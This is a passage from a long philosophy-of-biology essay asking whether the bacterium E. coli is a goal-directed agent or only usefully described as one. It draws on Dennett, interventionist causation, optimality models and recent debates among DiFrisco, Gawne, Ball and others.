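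Random noise is another obstacle. In machines with a limited number of states, the condition depends on which changes of state are possible, not on how likely they are. Suppose the two-state switch ends up in the wrong position once in a million minutes. After a minute with sugar, it is almost always on, but it might be off. Both positions must therefore be assigned the same belief, the one Bayes' rule gives after sugar. Even this tiny error rate leaves only trivial interpretations, and the activity of CheA in a real cell fluctuates much more.

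A usable method would have to allow beliefs that are only approximately right. Virgo and colleagues expect similar conditions to exist for approximate updating, but do not supply them. Biehl and Virgo also require exact updating, and they say they did not base their choice of assumptions on what is realistic for living organisms.

Virgo and colleagues cite work closer to biology, including a 2021 paper by Nakamura and Kobayashi that connects the bacterial chemotaxis network with optimal filtering, the best possible way to estimate a changing quantity from noisy signals. Such a match can show that the network behaves like a good estimator of a particular quantity. But someone still has to propose the quantity, and the two-state switch shows that a different proposal may fit the same mechanism equally well.

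## Would a perfect mechanistic model make the agent description unnecessary?

Suppose biologists had a perfect mechanistic model of *E. coli* that covered every molecule in the cell and the water around it, and instantly predicted every run and tumble. Saying that the cell was looking for food would add nothing to these predictions. On this view, we describe the cell as having goals only to save effort, and we could stop once a computer did the calculations.

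Bourrat and Barron agree that physics and chemistry could in principle explain everything a bacterium does. They call a system that maintains itself and reproduces teleological in a weak sense if it also has a complete physical explanation, and in a strong sense if only goals could explain it. They leave the strong sense out of biology. They point out that explanations by purpose are short, suggest hypotheses, need little computation, and work even when nobody knows the details. A perfect, instant model would remove most of these benefits, because they depend on what people do not know or cannot calculate.

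In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that even a perfect predictor would lose something by ignoring goals. He grants that physical predictions are more accurate than predictions from design, which are more accurate than predictions from beliefs and desires, although each gain in accuracy requires more computation.

### What the Martians would miss

Dennett gave his reason in *True Believers*, in answer to an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. The example involves Martians who predict events on Wall Street particle by particle and never think of people as wanting or believing anything. When a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 General Motors shares, they predict each movement of his fingers and each vibration of his vocal cords. But the market would have reacted the same way if the broker had moved and spoken differently, or if someone else had placed the order. Martians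 who did not see this would miss a real pattern in human behaviour. Dennett compares them to someone who does not realise that different spark plugs can work equally well in the same engine.

He also imagines a prediction contest between a human and a Martian. A woman answers her phone and learns that someone is coming home within the hour with the boss and will buy wine on the way. The human overhears her and predicts that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction only after calculating every turn and every narrowly avoided collision. The human's success would look like magic to a Martian who knew nothing of goals.

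If an experimenter releases a thousand bacteria at one point in a gradient, each takes its own path, but on average they drift towards the attractant. A perfect mechanistic model would produce all thousand paths, but its output would not include a description of what they have in common.

A critic can reply that the Martians could easily find the pattern by changing the broker's finger movements in their model, running it again and seeing that the market reacts in the same way. So Dennett's argument shows only that a complete list of particle movements does not make the pattern explicit, not that the physics leaves anything out. One can still ask whether the pattern has to involve goals.

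### Patterns as short descriptions

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list, whether or not anyone has found that description. Take a picture made of 900 dots, each black or white. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form evenly spaced black bars with nine errors, one can instead send the rule for the bars and the positions of the errors. Suppose the rule takes 100 bits. Ten bits are enough to pick out any one of the 900 dots, so the errors take another 90 bits, and the whole picture takes 190. If each dot is black or white at random, there will almost never be a description much shorter than the full list.

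Often we do not need to specify every dot, and the description "bars with 1% errors" is enough. People can reasonably prefer different descriptions. Dennett imagines Jones, who uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, and Brown, who uses a complicated pattern that also predicts some of what Jones treats as noise. If Jones and Brown both make money betting on the next dot, Dennett counts both patterns as real.

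His next example is a world in which everyone has the perfect mechanistic model. John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of squares, each on or off. At every step, a square with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is, a square with exactly three is on at the next step, and every other square is off. A certain group of five squares, the "glider", moves one square diagonally every four steps. A computer could find where a glider will be after 400 steps on an otherwise empty grid of 200 by 200 squares by applying the rule 16 million times, but a person could divide 400 by four to work out that it will have moved 100 squares diagonally.

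In principle, someone could also assemble gliders and other shapes into a giant computer that plays chess. An observer who recognised it as a chess player could predict its next move by working out the best move, instead of following trillions of squares through hundreds of thousands of steps.

A glider can be described briefly and accurately, in a way that is quick to use, without mentioning a goal. Describing the chess player by its goal is much shorter than describing it even in terms of gliders. *E. coli*'s swimming is more like the glider, because a rule for it that mentions no goal is about as short as one that does.

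Knowing a single cell's goal barely shortens a record of its behaviour. Suppose a researcher watches a cell for 1,000 seconds and notes whether it tumbled in each second. If tumbles come at random about once a second, the record takes about 950 bits. Knowing how the attractant was changing can shorten the record only by as much information as reached the cell's behaviour. In the middle gradient that Mattingly and colleagues tested, this was about 0.009 bits per second, or nine bits over the whole record. Knowing the goal therefore shortens the record by at most about 1%.

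The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* points out that Dennett considers a single signal, and that it is easier to describe a statistical ensemble, the range of signals a process can produce. For example, nobody can compress a particular series of coin tosses, but anyone can produce similar series by tossing a coin. The useful pattern for *E. coli* is also in the ensemble. In the same gradient, a large population climbs an average of about 0.9 millimetres in 1,000 seconds. But physicists can describe this speed without referring to goals.

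McAllister notes that data contain many patterns, so anyone who calls only some of them real needs an argument for the choice. Dennett accepts that two conflicting patterns can be equally real and that the choice between them may be practical. This makes his view hard to refute, but it also means that compression alone cannot show that a bacterium has one goal and not another.

### Causes at the right level

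Philosophers of causation have a different way to choose between descriptions. In the "interventionist" account, *X* causes *Y* in given background conditions if some intervention would change *Y* by changing *X* from one value to another (Woodward 2018, *Explanatory autonomy*). A good explanation, in this account, shows what would have happened if things had been different.

Many causes pass this test, and some are more informative than others. *Proportionality* (2021) retells Stephen Yablo's example of Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck only at red targets. Sophie pecks at a scarlet target. She would also have pecked if it had been crimson, but not if it had been a color other than red. Yablo concludes that "red" is the cause and that "scarlet" is too specific. Woodward would allow that both are causes, since changing the target from scarlet to green would stop her pecking, but "red" shows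 more fully when she does and doesn't peck. He and Yablo call such a cause more "proportional" to its effect.

Woodward also argues that a perfect physical theory would not already contain every higher-level explanation, because an explanation has to show what the outcome depends on, and it is not enough that someone could derive this in principle. In the mid-1950s, the physicist Richard Feynman said he did not understand why some materials become superconducting, although he had helped create the theory that describes their electrons. Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer later supplied the explanation by showing what superconductivity depends on.

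Woodward argues that this difference does not matter only to creatures who cannot do the derivation in their heads, because there is also an objective difference between claiming that a mathematical proof exists and writing it down. This seems right, and it applies to the perfect model of *E. coli*. A user could run the model to find out what would have happened in any given case, but each run would cover only one case. The user would still have to compare runs and state the pattern, and that statement would be the explanation.

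It is harder to say how general a cause should be. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that the interventionist account recommends explanations that are either too detailed or so general that they are almost empty. An almost empty explanation of why an *E. coli* cell ran for longer would be that "something happened that lengthens runs", which fits the effect perfectly but explains nothing. Woodward agrees that the earlier definitions of proportionality were inadequate and offers a revised one. *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* raises the further difficulty that proportionality counts against any summary that loses some information about the effect. Agent descriptions of bacteria lose a lot of this information, so they need some other justification.

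### Several routes to a longer run

Suppose that ribose binds to the receptor Trg, which slows an enzyme and makes a cell's run last longer. Serine would have slowed the same enzyme and also lengthened the run, but by binding to a different receptor, Tsr. "Ribose bound to Trg" is therefore too specific to be the best explanation of the longer run. A better explanation is that the cell ran for longer because attractant was increasing.

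*Autonomy generalised*, which builds on Woodward's account, would treat this as a case where a higher-level fact makes some lower-level details irrelevant. Once we know the level of phosphorylated CheY at the motors, it no longer matters which receptor caused it. Other details still matter, such as how strongly the motors respond to CheY. *B. subtilis* uses the same proteins as *E. coli* in a partly opposite way, so a statement about CheY fails for one of the two species, but "attractant was increasing" works for both.

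So far, this argument supports a higher-level description, but not one that includes a goal. To see whether we can replace "attractant" with "food", we have to vary them separately. Adler did this with attractants the cell couldn't use and nutrients it didn't detect. His results show that the run depends on whether the receptors detect the chemical, not on whether the cell can eat it. By the interventionist standard, the right explanation of this particular run is a simplified mechanism without a goal.

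Unlike *E. coli*, people can learn of the same opportunity in many ways, so it helps to explain their behaviour by what they believe and want. In Dennett's example, a restaurant sign offering a free lunch attracts more people in New York than in Tokyo, and changing the lettering matters much less than changing what readers take the sign to mean. A person could also hear about the lunch from a friend. *E. coli* can respond only to the few kinds of signal for which it has receptors, and it can't work out from other evidence that food is nearby.

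Ribose's value as food matters more for explaining why the cell has a receptor for it. If ribose had been useless to the cell's ancestors and had not signalled anything useful, selection would not have favoured cells that swam towards it. Nobody can repeat that history, but small-scale experiments have changed which responses are useful to cells. When maltose stopped following lactose, for example, cells evolved to prepare for maltose much less. Whether a response helps a cell therefore makes little difference to what the cell does in the next second, but it can greatly affect which responses its descendants have.

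### Comparing three descriptions

We can compare the agent description with both a full simulation and a simplified mechanism. The second comparison is the important one, because almost any summary is shorter and faster to use than a simulation of every molecule.

| Question | Full simulation | Simplified mechanism without goals | Agent description |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will this cell next tumble? | exact, if the model is perfect | a probability | hardly any help |
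| What happens if the cell makes twice as much CheR? | it tumbles more and adapts faster | the same answer, in two lines of algebra | no answer |
| How does *B. subtilis* respond to rising attractant? | needs a new model | wrong if copied from *E. coli* without changes | its runs last longer |
| How will cells that waste glycerol evolve on it? | needs every cell, mutation and generation | the reactions allow many outcomes | they will waste less |
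| Is a cell defective if it swims away from food? | no answer | no answer | yes |

The agent description is the worst of the three in the first two rows. It is short and quick to use, but so is the simplified mechanism, which also gives better answers. Any case for describing the organism in terms of goals has to rest on the other rows.

The prediction about *B. subtilis* comes from what its swimming has to achieve and from the physics of small cells. A biologist could make the same prediction from a rule that doesn't mention goals, such as "bacteria that climb gradients by running and tumbling usually run for longer when attractant is increasing". But she would first have to survey many species, and the rule would not explain why differently built cells behave alike.

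For the glycerol cultures, a simplified mechanistic model is a stronger alternative to the agent description. A population geneticist can say that faster-growing variants will become more common, and calculate how quickly, without saying that anything has a goal. Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, acknowledges that biologists often derive results this way and then translate them into talk of agents. He thinks the translation still matters because people solve many problems more easily when they picture agents with goals, and so notice patterns and effects they would otherwise miss. If this claim about human psychology is true, agent descriptions are valuable to biologists, but a being that could reason as well about gene frequencies as about agents would not need them.

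Gardner also holds that a trait can have an optimum only relative to an agent with a goal, which seems too strong. One can ask which amount of a protein gives the fastest growth without imagining that anyone wants that result, just as one can ask which angle throws a ball furthest. The word "goal" adds a reason to care about growth rather than another quantity, such as the heat a cell gives off, and for a bacterium that reason comes from natural selection.

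The standard of success and failure in the last row has the same source. A response fails if it does not do what earlier versions did to help the cell's ancestors reproduce. A much larger mechanistic model, covering millions of years, could in principle include the record of those ancestors. Someone would then have to work out from that record which effects of each part of the cell had kept that part in existence, and the result would be a list of what the parts are for.

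Researchers already use such standards to correct their models. Macklin and colleagues knew their whole-cell model had faults because the simulated cells grew too slowly. They could have compared many other quantities with experiments, but slow growth was an obvious sign that something important was wrong.

A goal can also suggest which mechanism to look for, as robust adaptation suggested a running total. If a cell has too little memory to compare concentrations over time, a biologist will look for another way it could find nutrients. A perfect model would contain the mechanism, but she might not recognise the running total among thousands of variables unless she knew what it was for.

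### Why natural selection makes goals fit

Dennett writes of regularities "preserved under selection pressure". A bird's wing follows principles of aerodynamics because wings that did so worked better, and the bird doesn't need to represent those principles. A cell can likewise behave as if it had a goal without containing a description of that goal.

A calculation shows how this works and why the fit is usually only approximate. Suppose again that lac protein at level *Z* changes a cell's growth by 4*Z* − 2*Z*² percent when lactose is plentiful, so the best level is 1. A mutant with this level appears in a population with some other level, starting as one cell in a million. The table shows how long the mutant's descendants take to make up half of the population.

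| Level in the rest of the population | Mutant's advantage in growth rate | Generations until the mutant makes up half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 0.5% | about 4,000 |
| 0.9 | about 0.02% | about 100,000 |

The population that was five times closer to the optimum takes 25 times as long to reach it, because the advantage shrinks with the square of the distance. Selection therefore removes large errors faster than small ones. When the advantage is small enough, chance determines which variant spreads. An observer who assumes that cells have the best level will often be nearly right, but has little reason to expect cells to have exactly that level.

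Knowing an organism's goal also doesn't tell us which mechanism it uses to reach it. In *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, Watson (2023) distinguishes how a system works from why it works that way rather than another. Describing the mechanism can explain how the system works without explaining why it works that way. But Watson thinks that "it helped the organism survive and reproduce" doesn't explain why either, because there are many ways to survive and reproduce. For example, to explain the difference between *E. coli* and *B. subtilis*, we need to know which mutations occurred and in what order, as well as what was useful.

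Watson compares two small artificial neural networks that give the right answer in all four cases used to train them, but have different internal rules and disagree on half of all possible inputs. Selection likewise acts only on how organisms do in the conditions they meet. Two bacteria could be equally good at finding food in the gut but behave quite differently in a flask with chemicals that neither lineage had encountered. An agent description that works well in the gut may therefore fail in the flask.

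The agent description also tends to fail when the surroundings have changed faster than selection could act, as they do for a gut bacterium in a warm flask full of oxygen. Without selection, success in one setting gives no reason to expect success in another. The floating chains of nickel spheres that beim Graben describes may look like predators, but no earlier chains left more descendants by catching spheres. If an obstacle blocked a chain's path to a loose sphere, we would have no reason to expect the chain to get around the obstacle, unless the physics happened to take it there.

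### When the purpose is invented

Explaining a trait by natural selection is easy to get wrong. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised what they called the adaptationist programme. The spandrels of the title are the tapering triangular spaces between the arches under the domes of St Mark's in Venice. Anyone who puts a dome on round arches has to fill such spaces somehow, but the mosaics in St Mark's fill them so well that a visitor might think the builders made the spaces for the mosaics.

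Gould and Lewontin accused biologists of dividing an organism into separate traits, making up a purpose for each, and replacing a story that fails with another of the same kind. They said biologists seldom consider that a trait may be a by-product of something else, a result of chance, or a consequence of how the organism develops. They also said biologists too easily infer that a trait evolved for what it does now.

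Several explanations of *E. coli*'s behavior may be true, but the fact that they are easy to come up with is not evidence for them. These include the explanation of the link between warmth and low oxygen, and the suggestion that limited resources and competing goals might explain the cell's poor sensing.

Ernst Mayr replied in 1983 that biologists have to try explaining a trait by selection first, because they can test such explanations but can't directly prove that the trait arose by chance. That is a reasonable argument for asking what a trait is for, but not for accepting the first plausible answer. Biologists can also test some alternatives, for example by checking whether a trait changes when selection on it changes.

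Geoff Parker and John Maynard Smith argued in 1990 that a biologist who builds an optimality model assumes selection has been effective and tests whether she has understood how a trait helps and harms fitness, and what constrains it. She is not testing whether nature is optimal. If the model fails, she has probably misunderstood one of these things. This is a productive way to work, as long as she measures the trait's effects on fitness independently. Otherwise she can keep adjusting her estimates of them until the model fits, which is what Gould and Lewontin complained about.

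Gardner similarly distinguishes between a trait having an optimum and reaching it, and he thinks that no trait ever fully does the latter. Biologists can still predict how a trait will differ between environments. In the lac example, they can predict that cells will evolve to make more of the protein where lactose is more plentiful, even if no population makes exactly the best amount. Gardner complains that Okasha's book spends too much time on whether organisms fit the concept of an agent and too little on what biologists can predict with it. He notes that science is full of useful fictions, such as point masses and fractional numbers of rabbits, and argues that biologists should also judge the idea of an agent by its usefulness.

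Biologists also have to say which agent has the goal. Bourrat and Barron warn about getting this wrong with worker bees, because biologists had mistakenly thought the queen was in control. In the 1960s, the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards made a similar mistake on a larger scale when he explained behaviour by the good of the group, without adequately considering how selection affects individuals within it.

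Gardner's rule is that a group can count as an agent only if selection among its members is absent or negligible, as when they are all genetically identical. In a clone of *E. coli*, the same behavior is best for the cell's genes and for the group, so it does not matter which of the two a biologist calls the agent. The choice can matter a great deal once mutants appear. For example, if cells release an enzyme that digests food outside them, a mutant that makes none can eat the food without using energy to make the enzyme. A biologist who treats the group as the agent will expect every cell to make the enzyme, and may not predict that the mutants will spread.

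Bourrat and Barron warn of two risks in explaining things by their purpose. The explanation may not hold outside the conditions in which it worked. For example, saying that a heart is for pumping blood is useful, but it does not predict what a heart will do outside a body. People may also forget the "as if" and take the purpose literally. Levin and Dennett have accused biologists of "teleophobia", an irrational fear of purpose language, but Bourrat and Barron think that "teleophilia", the habit of ascribing goals to everything, does at least as much harm.

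A full simulation would help with the first risk, because researchers could use it to find conditions where a supposed goal stops predicting what the cell does. Experiments such as Adler's can also find these conditions. In either case, a researcher still has to think of testing whether everything that attracts the cell is food, and the idea that the cell is looking for food makes that an obvious test.

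## Are bacteria agents, or only usefully described as agents?

A biologist can find it useful to say that *E. coli* looks for food without believing that it literally does. But some philosophers and biologists hold that bacteria really are agents, though they do not usually mean that bacteria have minds. Rosslenbroich and colleagues (2024), in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, draw on the historian Jessica Riskin, who argues that from the seventeenth century onwards scholars credited the activity of organisms to a divine engineer or to the mechanics of their parts, rather than to the organisms themselves.

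Those who want to give the activity back to the organism disagree about what makes it an agent.

### Keeping oneself in existence

In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed that an agent must be a distinct individual, be a source of its own activity, and regulate that activity by some norm. Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio later developed a similar account, which Fulda explains and criticises in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*. A living cell constantly takes in energy and materials and uses them to rebuild itself. For example, its membrane holds its enzymes together, and its enzymes make the components of the membrane. For Moreno and Mossio, the cell's goal is to maintain this organisation, and its agency consists of the parts that help maintain it by regulating how the cell interacts with its surroundings. Their standard example is the flagellum, because it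 moves the cell towards nutrients.

On this account, a cell's goal of staying in existence does not depend on an observer, because the cell ceases to exist if its parts stop maintaining each other. But Fulda objects that organisms can fail at something without ceasing to exist. An animal that misses an insect usually survives, and so does a bacterium that swims the wrong way for a minute. It is hard to say what either has failed to do if its only goal is to stay in existence.

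Self-maintenance also explains less about how *E. coli* swims than one might expect. Adler's experiments showed that most of its receptors respond to a chemical whether or not the cell can use it. The receptor Aer fits the self-maintenance account better because it responds to the cell's energy supply.

### Responding to what the surroundings offer

In *Natural Agency*, Fulda (2017) argues that bacteria are too adaptive to be mere automata but lack the open-ended responsiveness of thinking agents. He defends an "ecological" account of agency, which draws on the philosopher Denis Walsh's work and starts from behaviour instead of internal organisation. On this account, an agent has a repertoire of possible responses and tends to produce the one its goal requires in the circumstances. Those circumstances include "affordances", features of the surroundings that help or hinder the agent. For example,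 glucose is a nutrient only for a cell that can digest it, so its value as food depends on both the sugar and the cell.

These concepts are defined in terms of each other, which Fulda thinks is acceptable. He compares agency to viscosity. Honey, water and milk consist of different molecules, but physicists can describe how all three flow without tracking them. Similarly, a cheetah runs down its prey and an amoeba engulfs its own, but the goal of catching prey can explain both behaviors. Fulda admits that this account does not specify which physical systems can be agents, so he proposes combining it with the self-maintenance account, which describes how a cell's parts make agency possible.

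Part of his argument can be tested directly. Fulda writes that if the pathway a bacterium uses to climb a glucose gradient had failed, the bacterium would have used another response from its repertoire. This is largely false for *E. coli*'s swimming, because a cell that loses CheY or CheB can no longer climb the gradient, and no backup takes over. The claim is truer of metabolism, where a cell that lacks an enzyme can often make what it needs by another route. By this standard, *E. coli* shows more agency in its metabolism than in its swimming.

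### Settling conflicts between goals

In *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, Desmond argues that pursuing a goal is not enough to make something an agent. A robot lawnmower pursues a goal, but its designer decided in advance how it would respond. Natural selection may likewise have fixed how a bacterium responds to ribose. Desmond therefore looks for situations in which an organism's inherited goals conflict and natural selection has provided no rule for choosing between them.

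He compares two judges. The first weighs the details of each case, while the second follows a table that takes 25% off the sentence for three mitigating factors and 30% for four. The second judge only calculates, because whoever wrote the table has already made the decision. A feeding gazelle that sees a lion approach may be more like the first judge. How long it keeps eating depends on its hunger, its fitness and whether it has young nearby, and natural selection may not have supplied a rule for every combination.

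*E. coli* can also meet conflicting signals. Serine attracts it and leucine repels it, both through the receptor Tsr. Oxygen can attract or repel it. Desmond reports that bacteria sometimes pause when signals compete, which suggests a conflict between goals. He leaves open whether they deliberate, because nobody has shown whether selection supplied a rule for resolving the conflict. Devices that control a cell's surroundings to within micrometres might settle this. Desmond would call chemotaxis agential if researchers could explain the irregular movements of individual cells only by each cell's particular circumstances.

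The evidence so far suggests that bacteria follow a rule. The receptors act on the same enzyme, CheA, so opposing signals can offset each other before they reach the motors. CheA's activity also fluctuates at random, but Desmond does not count random choice as deliberation. He also argues that behaviour under uncertainty may not follow any algorithm, because computer scientists have proved that certain decision problems with incomplete information are undecidable. But this proof shows only that no general procedure can solve every such problem. A particular system can still follow a simple rule. Biehl and Virgo's machine, for example, solved a problem of this type with a single threshold.

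### Agents at many levels

The biologist Michael Levin ascribes goals to cells and tissues as well as to whole organisms. Bourrat and Barron wrote partly in response to such claims. Their test for agency is whether a system can maintain itself and reproduce on its own, which excludes most tissues. Levin and Dennett use a less demanding test, which *E. coli* easily passes. In their view, an agent must be built to use information to perform tasks, starting with preserving itself, but it need not have a mind.

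In 2022 Levin treated agency as a matter of degree. Roughly, a system has more agency if the best way to predict, control or communicate with it is to model it as having higher-level goals and preferences. On this definition, *E. coli* has little agency when it swims, since a simple rule without goals predicts its runs about as well as a model with them. The definition also makes an organism's agency depend on which description works best, so there is little difference between saying that the cell is an agent and saying that it is useful to describe it as one.

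### Direction from outside

In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) distinguish having a goal from being an agent. They call a system goal-directed if it returns to its course after a disturbance and can find that course from different starting points. They argue that this direction comes from a larger "field" that surrounds the system. For example, a dung beetle uses polarised light from the sky to leave a dung pile in a straight line. When researchers fitted beetles with small shields that blocked their view upwards, the beetles could not find their way.

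For *E. coli*, the field is the chemical gradient. A cell that tumbles onto a bad heading soon corrects its course, and cells drift towards the attractant from wherever they start. If someone stirs the flask until the gradient disappears, the cells no longer drift in any direction, although their machinery still works. The cells contain no map of where the attractant is.

However, the gradient alone does not determine the direction. A mutant whose motors responded in the opposite way would swim down the same gradient, so an experimenter can reverse the drift by reversing either the gradient or the response. Babcock and McShea accept that one has to know the internal mechanism to tell whether something will follow a field. Calling the gradient the source of the direction is therefore mostly a choice about which cause to emphasise.

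In their view, agency requires fields inside the organism. They contrast a swimmer whom a current carries away from the shore with one who swims away to escape noisy children. Both move persistently in one direction, but only the second swimmer's wants control the movement. By the same reasoning, a rock falling down a well is slightly goal-directed but has little agency. *E. coli* has some agency because it has structures nested inside one another and controls its own flagella. Phosphorylated CheY could be one of its internal fields, since it spreads through the cell and acts on all the flagellar motors.

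### DiFrisco and Gawne's critique

In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) argue that biologists should drop the concept of agency. They criticize the claim that all organisms have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determined activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They find this claim mainly in work by the biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek and by Walsh. They criticize Moreno and Mossio much less, whose account rests on cellular processes that biologists can explain without using the word "agency".

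The first objection is that natural selection already explains why organisms without minds have goals. To show that agency is something more, its defenders would have to find goals that selection does not explain. Selection can explain even why some insects lay their eggs on car bonnets, where the eggs die. It explains why the insects look for water, and they apparently mistake the shiny surface for it. A system also doesn't have a goal just because it reliably reaches some end state. Death is not an animal's goal, even though animals reliably die, whatever their starting point and however often they recover from disturbances.

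DiFrisco and Gawne also deny that agency is needed to explain behaviour that depends on context, or the influence of a whole system on its parts. Sultan and colleagues had argued that mechanisms cannot explain these. In a nerve cell, however, channels in the membrane affect the cell's voltage, and the voltage opens and closes the channels. Biologists explain this influence of the whole on its parts with an ordinary mechanism, without appealing to agency.

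Self-determination is even harder to test. To find out whether the whole cell, rather than one of its parts, causes a behaviour, an experimenter would have to change the whole without changing any part. Crushing a yeast cell or moving it elsewhere does not reveal what controls its division. DiFrisco and Gawne also reject the idea that the lac operon lets *E. coli* choose between sugars. They describe it as a system with more than one stable state. Some chemical mixtures and heated fluids also have more than one stable state, so if switching between such states were a choice, they would be making choices too.

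DiFrisco and Gawne look for a prediction or experiment that depends on agency, and they find none. Saying that a wound heals because the organism has the goal of healing does not predict when healing will fail. A biologist can block a signalling molecule and measure the effect, but nobody can remove the organism's agency to see whether the wound still heals. DiFrisco and Gawne challenge defenders of agency to show what the concept can do for research that existing explanations cannot do better.

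### Replies and later statements

In *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, the science writer Philip Ball replied that only some defenders of agency make the claims being criticized. He thinks agency arises from molecules and evolution but is still real, just as melting is real although it results from bonds between molecules breaking. In an earlier review for the John Templeton Foundation (2023), he made a similar comparison with consciousness and emotions, which people have even though atoms do not.

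Ball treats agency as something to explain, not as a rival to mechanisms or selection. Selection explains why animals have eyes, but explaining how they see also requires optics and neuroscience. Likewise, selection may explain why foxes chase hares, but not which way a particular hare will turn. Ball wants a general theory of how organisms combine information, set immediate goals and settle conflicts between those goals.

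This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that selection explains everything about behaviour, but DiFrisco and Gawne combine selection with mechanisms, which cover the optics and the hare's nervous system. Ball also compares agency with photosynthesis, a useful name for a set of molecular processes. Biologists can test a leaf for photosynthesis by measuring the gases it takes in and gives off, but they have no agreed test for agency.

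Ball's example of a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, is weaker still. He describes it as pursuing a bacterium much as a fox pursues a hare, with feedback between sensing and movement, but a phage has no motor and drifts until it bumps into a cell with a suitable receptor. A phage that misses a cell was therefore not necessarily following it.

The dispute continued in Ball's July 2026 essay for Quanta Magazine, *Is Life Just Different?* In it, DiFrisco says that talk of an organism's decisions is shorthand for a mechanism. He adds that the claim that organisms devise their own goals cannot be tested unless the organisms can report their mental states. Okasha says that "agency" is often just "a fancy synonym" for the ability to respond differently in different conditions. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, by contrast, thinks that all living organisms can act in the world as causes, for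 reasons of their own, but he does not want a strict definition that sorts everything into agents and non-agents.

Sultan says that DiFrisco and Gawne misunderstood her, and that the agency she describes is a physical result of natural processes, involves no desires or intentions, and can be tested. With Moczek and Walsh, she defines it as a system's capacity to take part in its own persistence by regulating itself in response to conditions. *E. coli* clearly has this capacity, for example when it adjusts the methyl groups on its receptors. But any living cell regulates itself in some way, so it is hard to see what observation would show that a living cell was not an agent. Ball concedes that no full theory of agency exists yet. Henry Potter, who works with Mitchell, suggests developing ways to measure different dimensions of agency, which would give experimenters something concrete to dispute.

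### A thermostat, a bubble and a virus

These accounts differ on what counts as an agent beyond ordinary organisms. A thermostat is an intelligent agent in the sense Okasha takes from artificial intelligence, but Fulda does not count it as an agent because its goal comes from a designer.

A bubble in boiling water has no designer. Surface tension squeezes it, while the pressure of the vapour pushes outwards, so it grows only if its radius is larger than

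*r* = 2*σ*/Δ*p*,

where *σ* is the surface tension and Δ*p* is the amount by which the vapour pressure exceeds the pressure of the water. In water at 105 °C under normal air pressure, *σ* is about 0.058 newtons per metre and Δ*p* about 19,500 pascals, so the critical radius is about 6 micrometres. A bubble with a radius of 20 micrometres will resume growing even if something shrinks it to 10. It will also grow from many different starting sizes, and the larger it gets, the safer it is from collapse.

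The bubble therefore persists and even seems to protect itself. But it has no parts that rebuild one another or regulate its exchanges with the water, so it fails Moreno and Mossio's test, as flames and hurricanes do. It also has no set of responses to select from.

A bubble at exactly the critical radius could either grow or collapse, much as Desmond's gazelle could either flee or keep eating. Desmond says of a similar case, a rock balanced on a precipice, that the laws of physics determine its behaviour in advance. But the gazelle obeys those laws too. Desmond answers that we should call something an agent only when doing so explains its behaviour better than an outside principle such as physics or natural selection does. If so, whether a bacterium deliberates may depend on how much biologists know about it.

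Viruses are harder to classify. Outside a cell, a virus does not feed, repair itself or make anything. But lambda, a phage that infects *E. coli*, has two ways to reproduce. It can multiply at once and burst the cell, or it can insert its DNA into the cell's chromosome and stay dormant. It goes dormant more often when several phages infect the same cell. This looks like a small repertoire of responses to circumstances, although the virus depends on the cell's machinery to carry them out.

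The table applies each definition to these cases. Most of the verdicts on the bubble and the virus are inferences from the definitions.

| Account | *E. coli* | Thermostat | Growing bubble | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-maintenance (Moreno and Mossio) | agent | not an agent | not an agent | not an agent outside a cell |
| Ecological (Fulda) | agent | not an agent | not an agent | borderline |
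| Deliberation (Desmond) | undecided | not an agent | not an agent | probably not an agent |
| Internal fields (Babcock and McShea) | some agency | very little | hardly any | very little |
| Organism-as-agent heuristic (Okasha) | useful | does not apply | does not apply | useful |

### What an experiment could decide

Some of these disagreements matter for experiments. Fulda's account suggests looking for alternative routes to a goal, so an experimenter can block one route and see whether the cell uses another. Adler's attractants that the cell cannot use similarly test the self-maintenance account, because the cell approaches them even though they do not help to maintain it.

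Researchers could test Desmond's account by exposing individual cells to many mixtures of attractants and repellents, working out a rule from half the results, and using it to predict the rest. Accurate predictions would be evidence against deliberation. Inaccurate ones would be harder to interpret, because the cells might be following a more complicated rule or behaving at random.

Resolving other disagreements would not change any measurement. Ball and DiFrisco can agree on every reaction in a bacterium, how selection shaped it and where it will swim next, and still disagree about whether to call it an agent. People can likewise agree on the facts but disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent, or whether the gradient or the cell is the "real" source of the cell's direction. Calling something an agent does not by itself predict anything, but Ball hopes that a theory of agency will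 eventually suggest new experiments. If it does, biologists will have a practical reason to adopt his usage.

### The heuristic without the thesis

Even if DiFrisco and Gawne are right that no bacterium is literally an agent, biologists could still describe *E. coli* as if it were one when they explain how it evolved. Dekel and Alon's predictions of how much lac protein cells would evolve to make depended on measurements of how the protein helped and hindered growth, not on whether cells have real goals. DiFrisco and Gawne say that explicitly metaphorical talk of agency is compatible with explanation by natural selection, but they object when biologists do not make the metaphor clear.

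A critic could reply that people tend to see goals where there are none. DiFrisco and Gawne cite experiments on statements such as "The Earth has an ozone layer in order to protect it from UV light". Even people who reject such statements given time to think tend to accept them when they have to answer within 3.2 seconds. Okasha, in *Teleonomy, Agency, Unity of Purpose*, asks whether attributing goals to organisms is a bias or a valuable heuristic. It can be both, since a bias may lead a biologist to propose a goal that leads to correct predictions. The experiments are a good reason to test such proposals but do not show that the proposals are wrong.

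Describing something as an agent can be useful whether or not it is one, and viruses are a clear example. A biologist can ask when phage lambda should wait instead of bursting its host, and answer by calculating which strategy would leave more copies. This works because selection has favoured viruses with better strategies.

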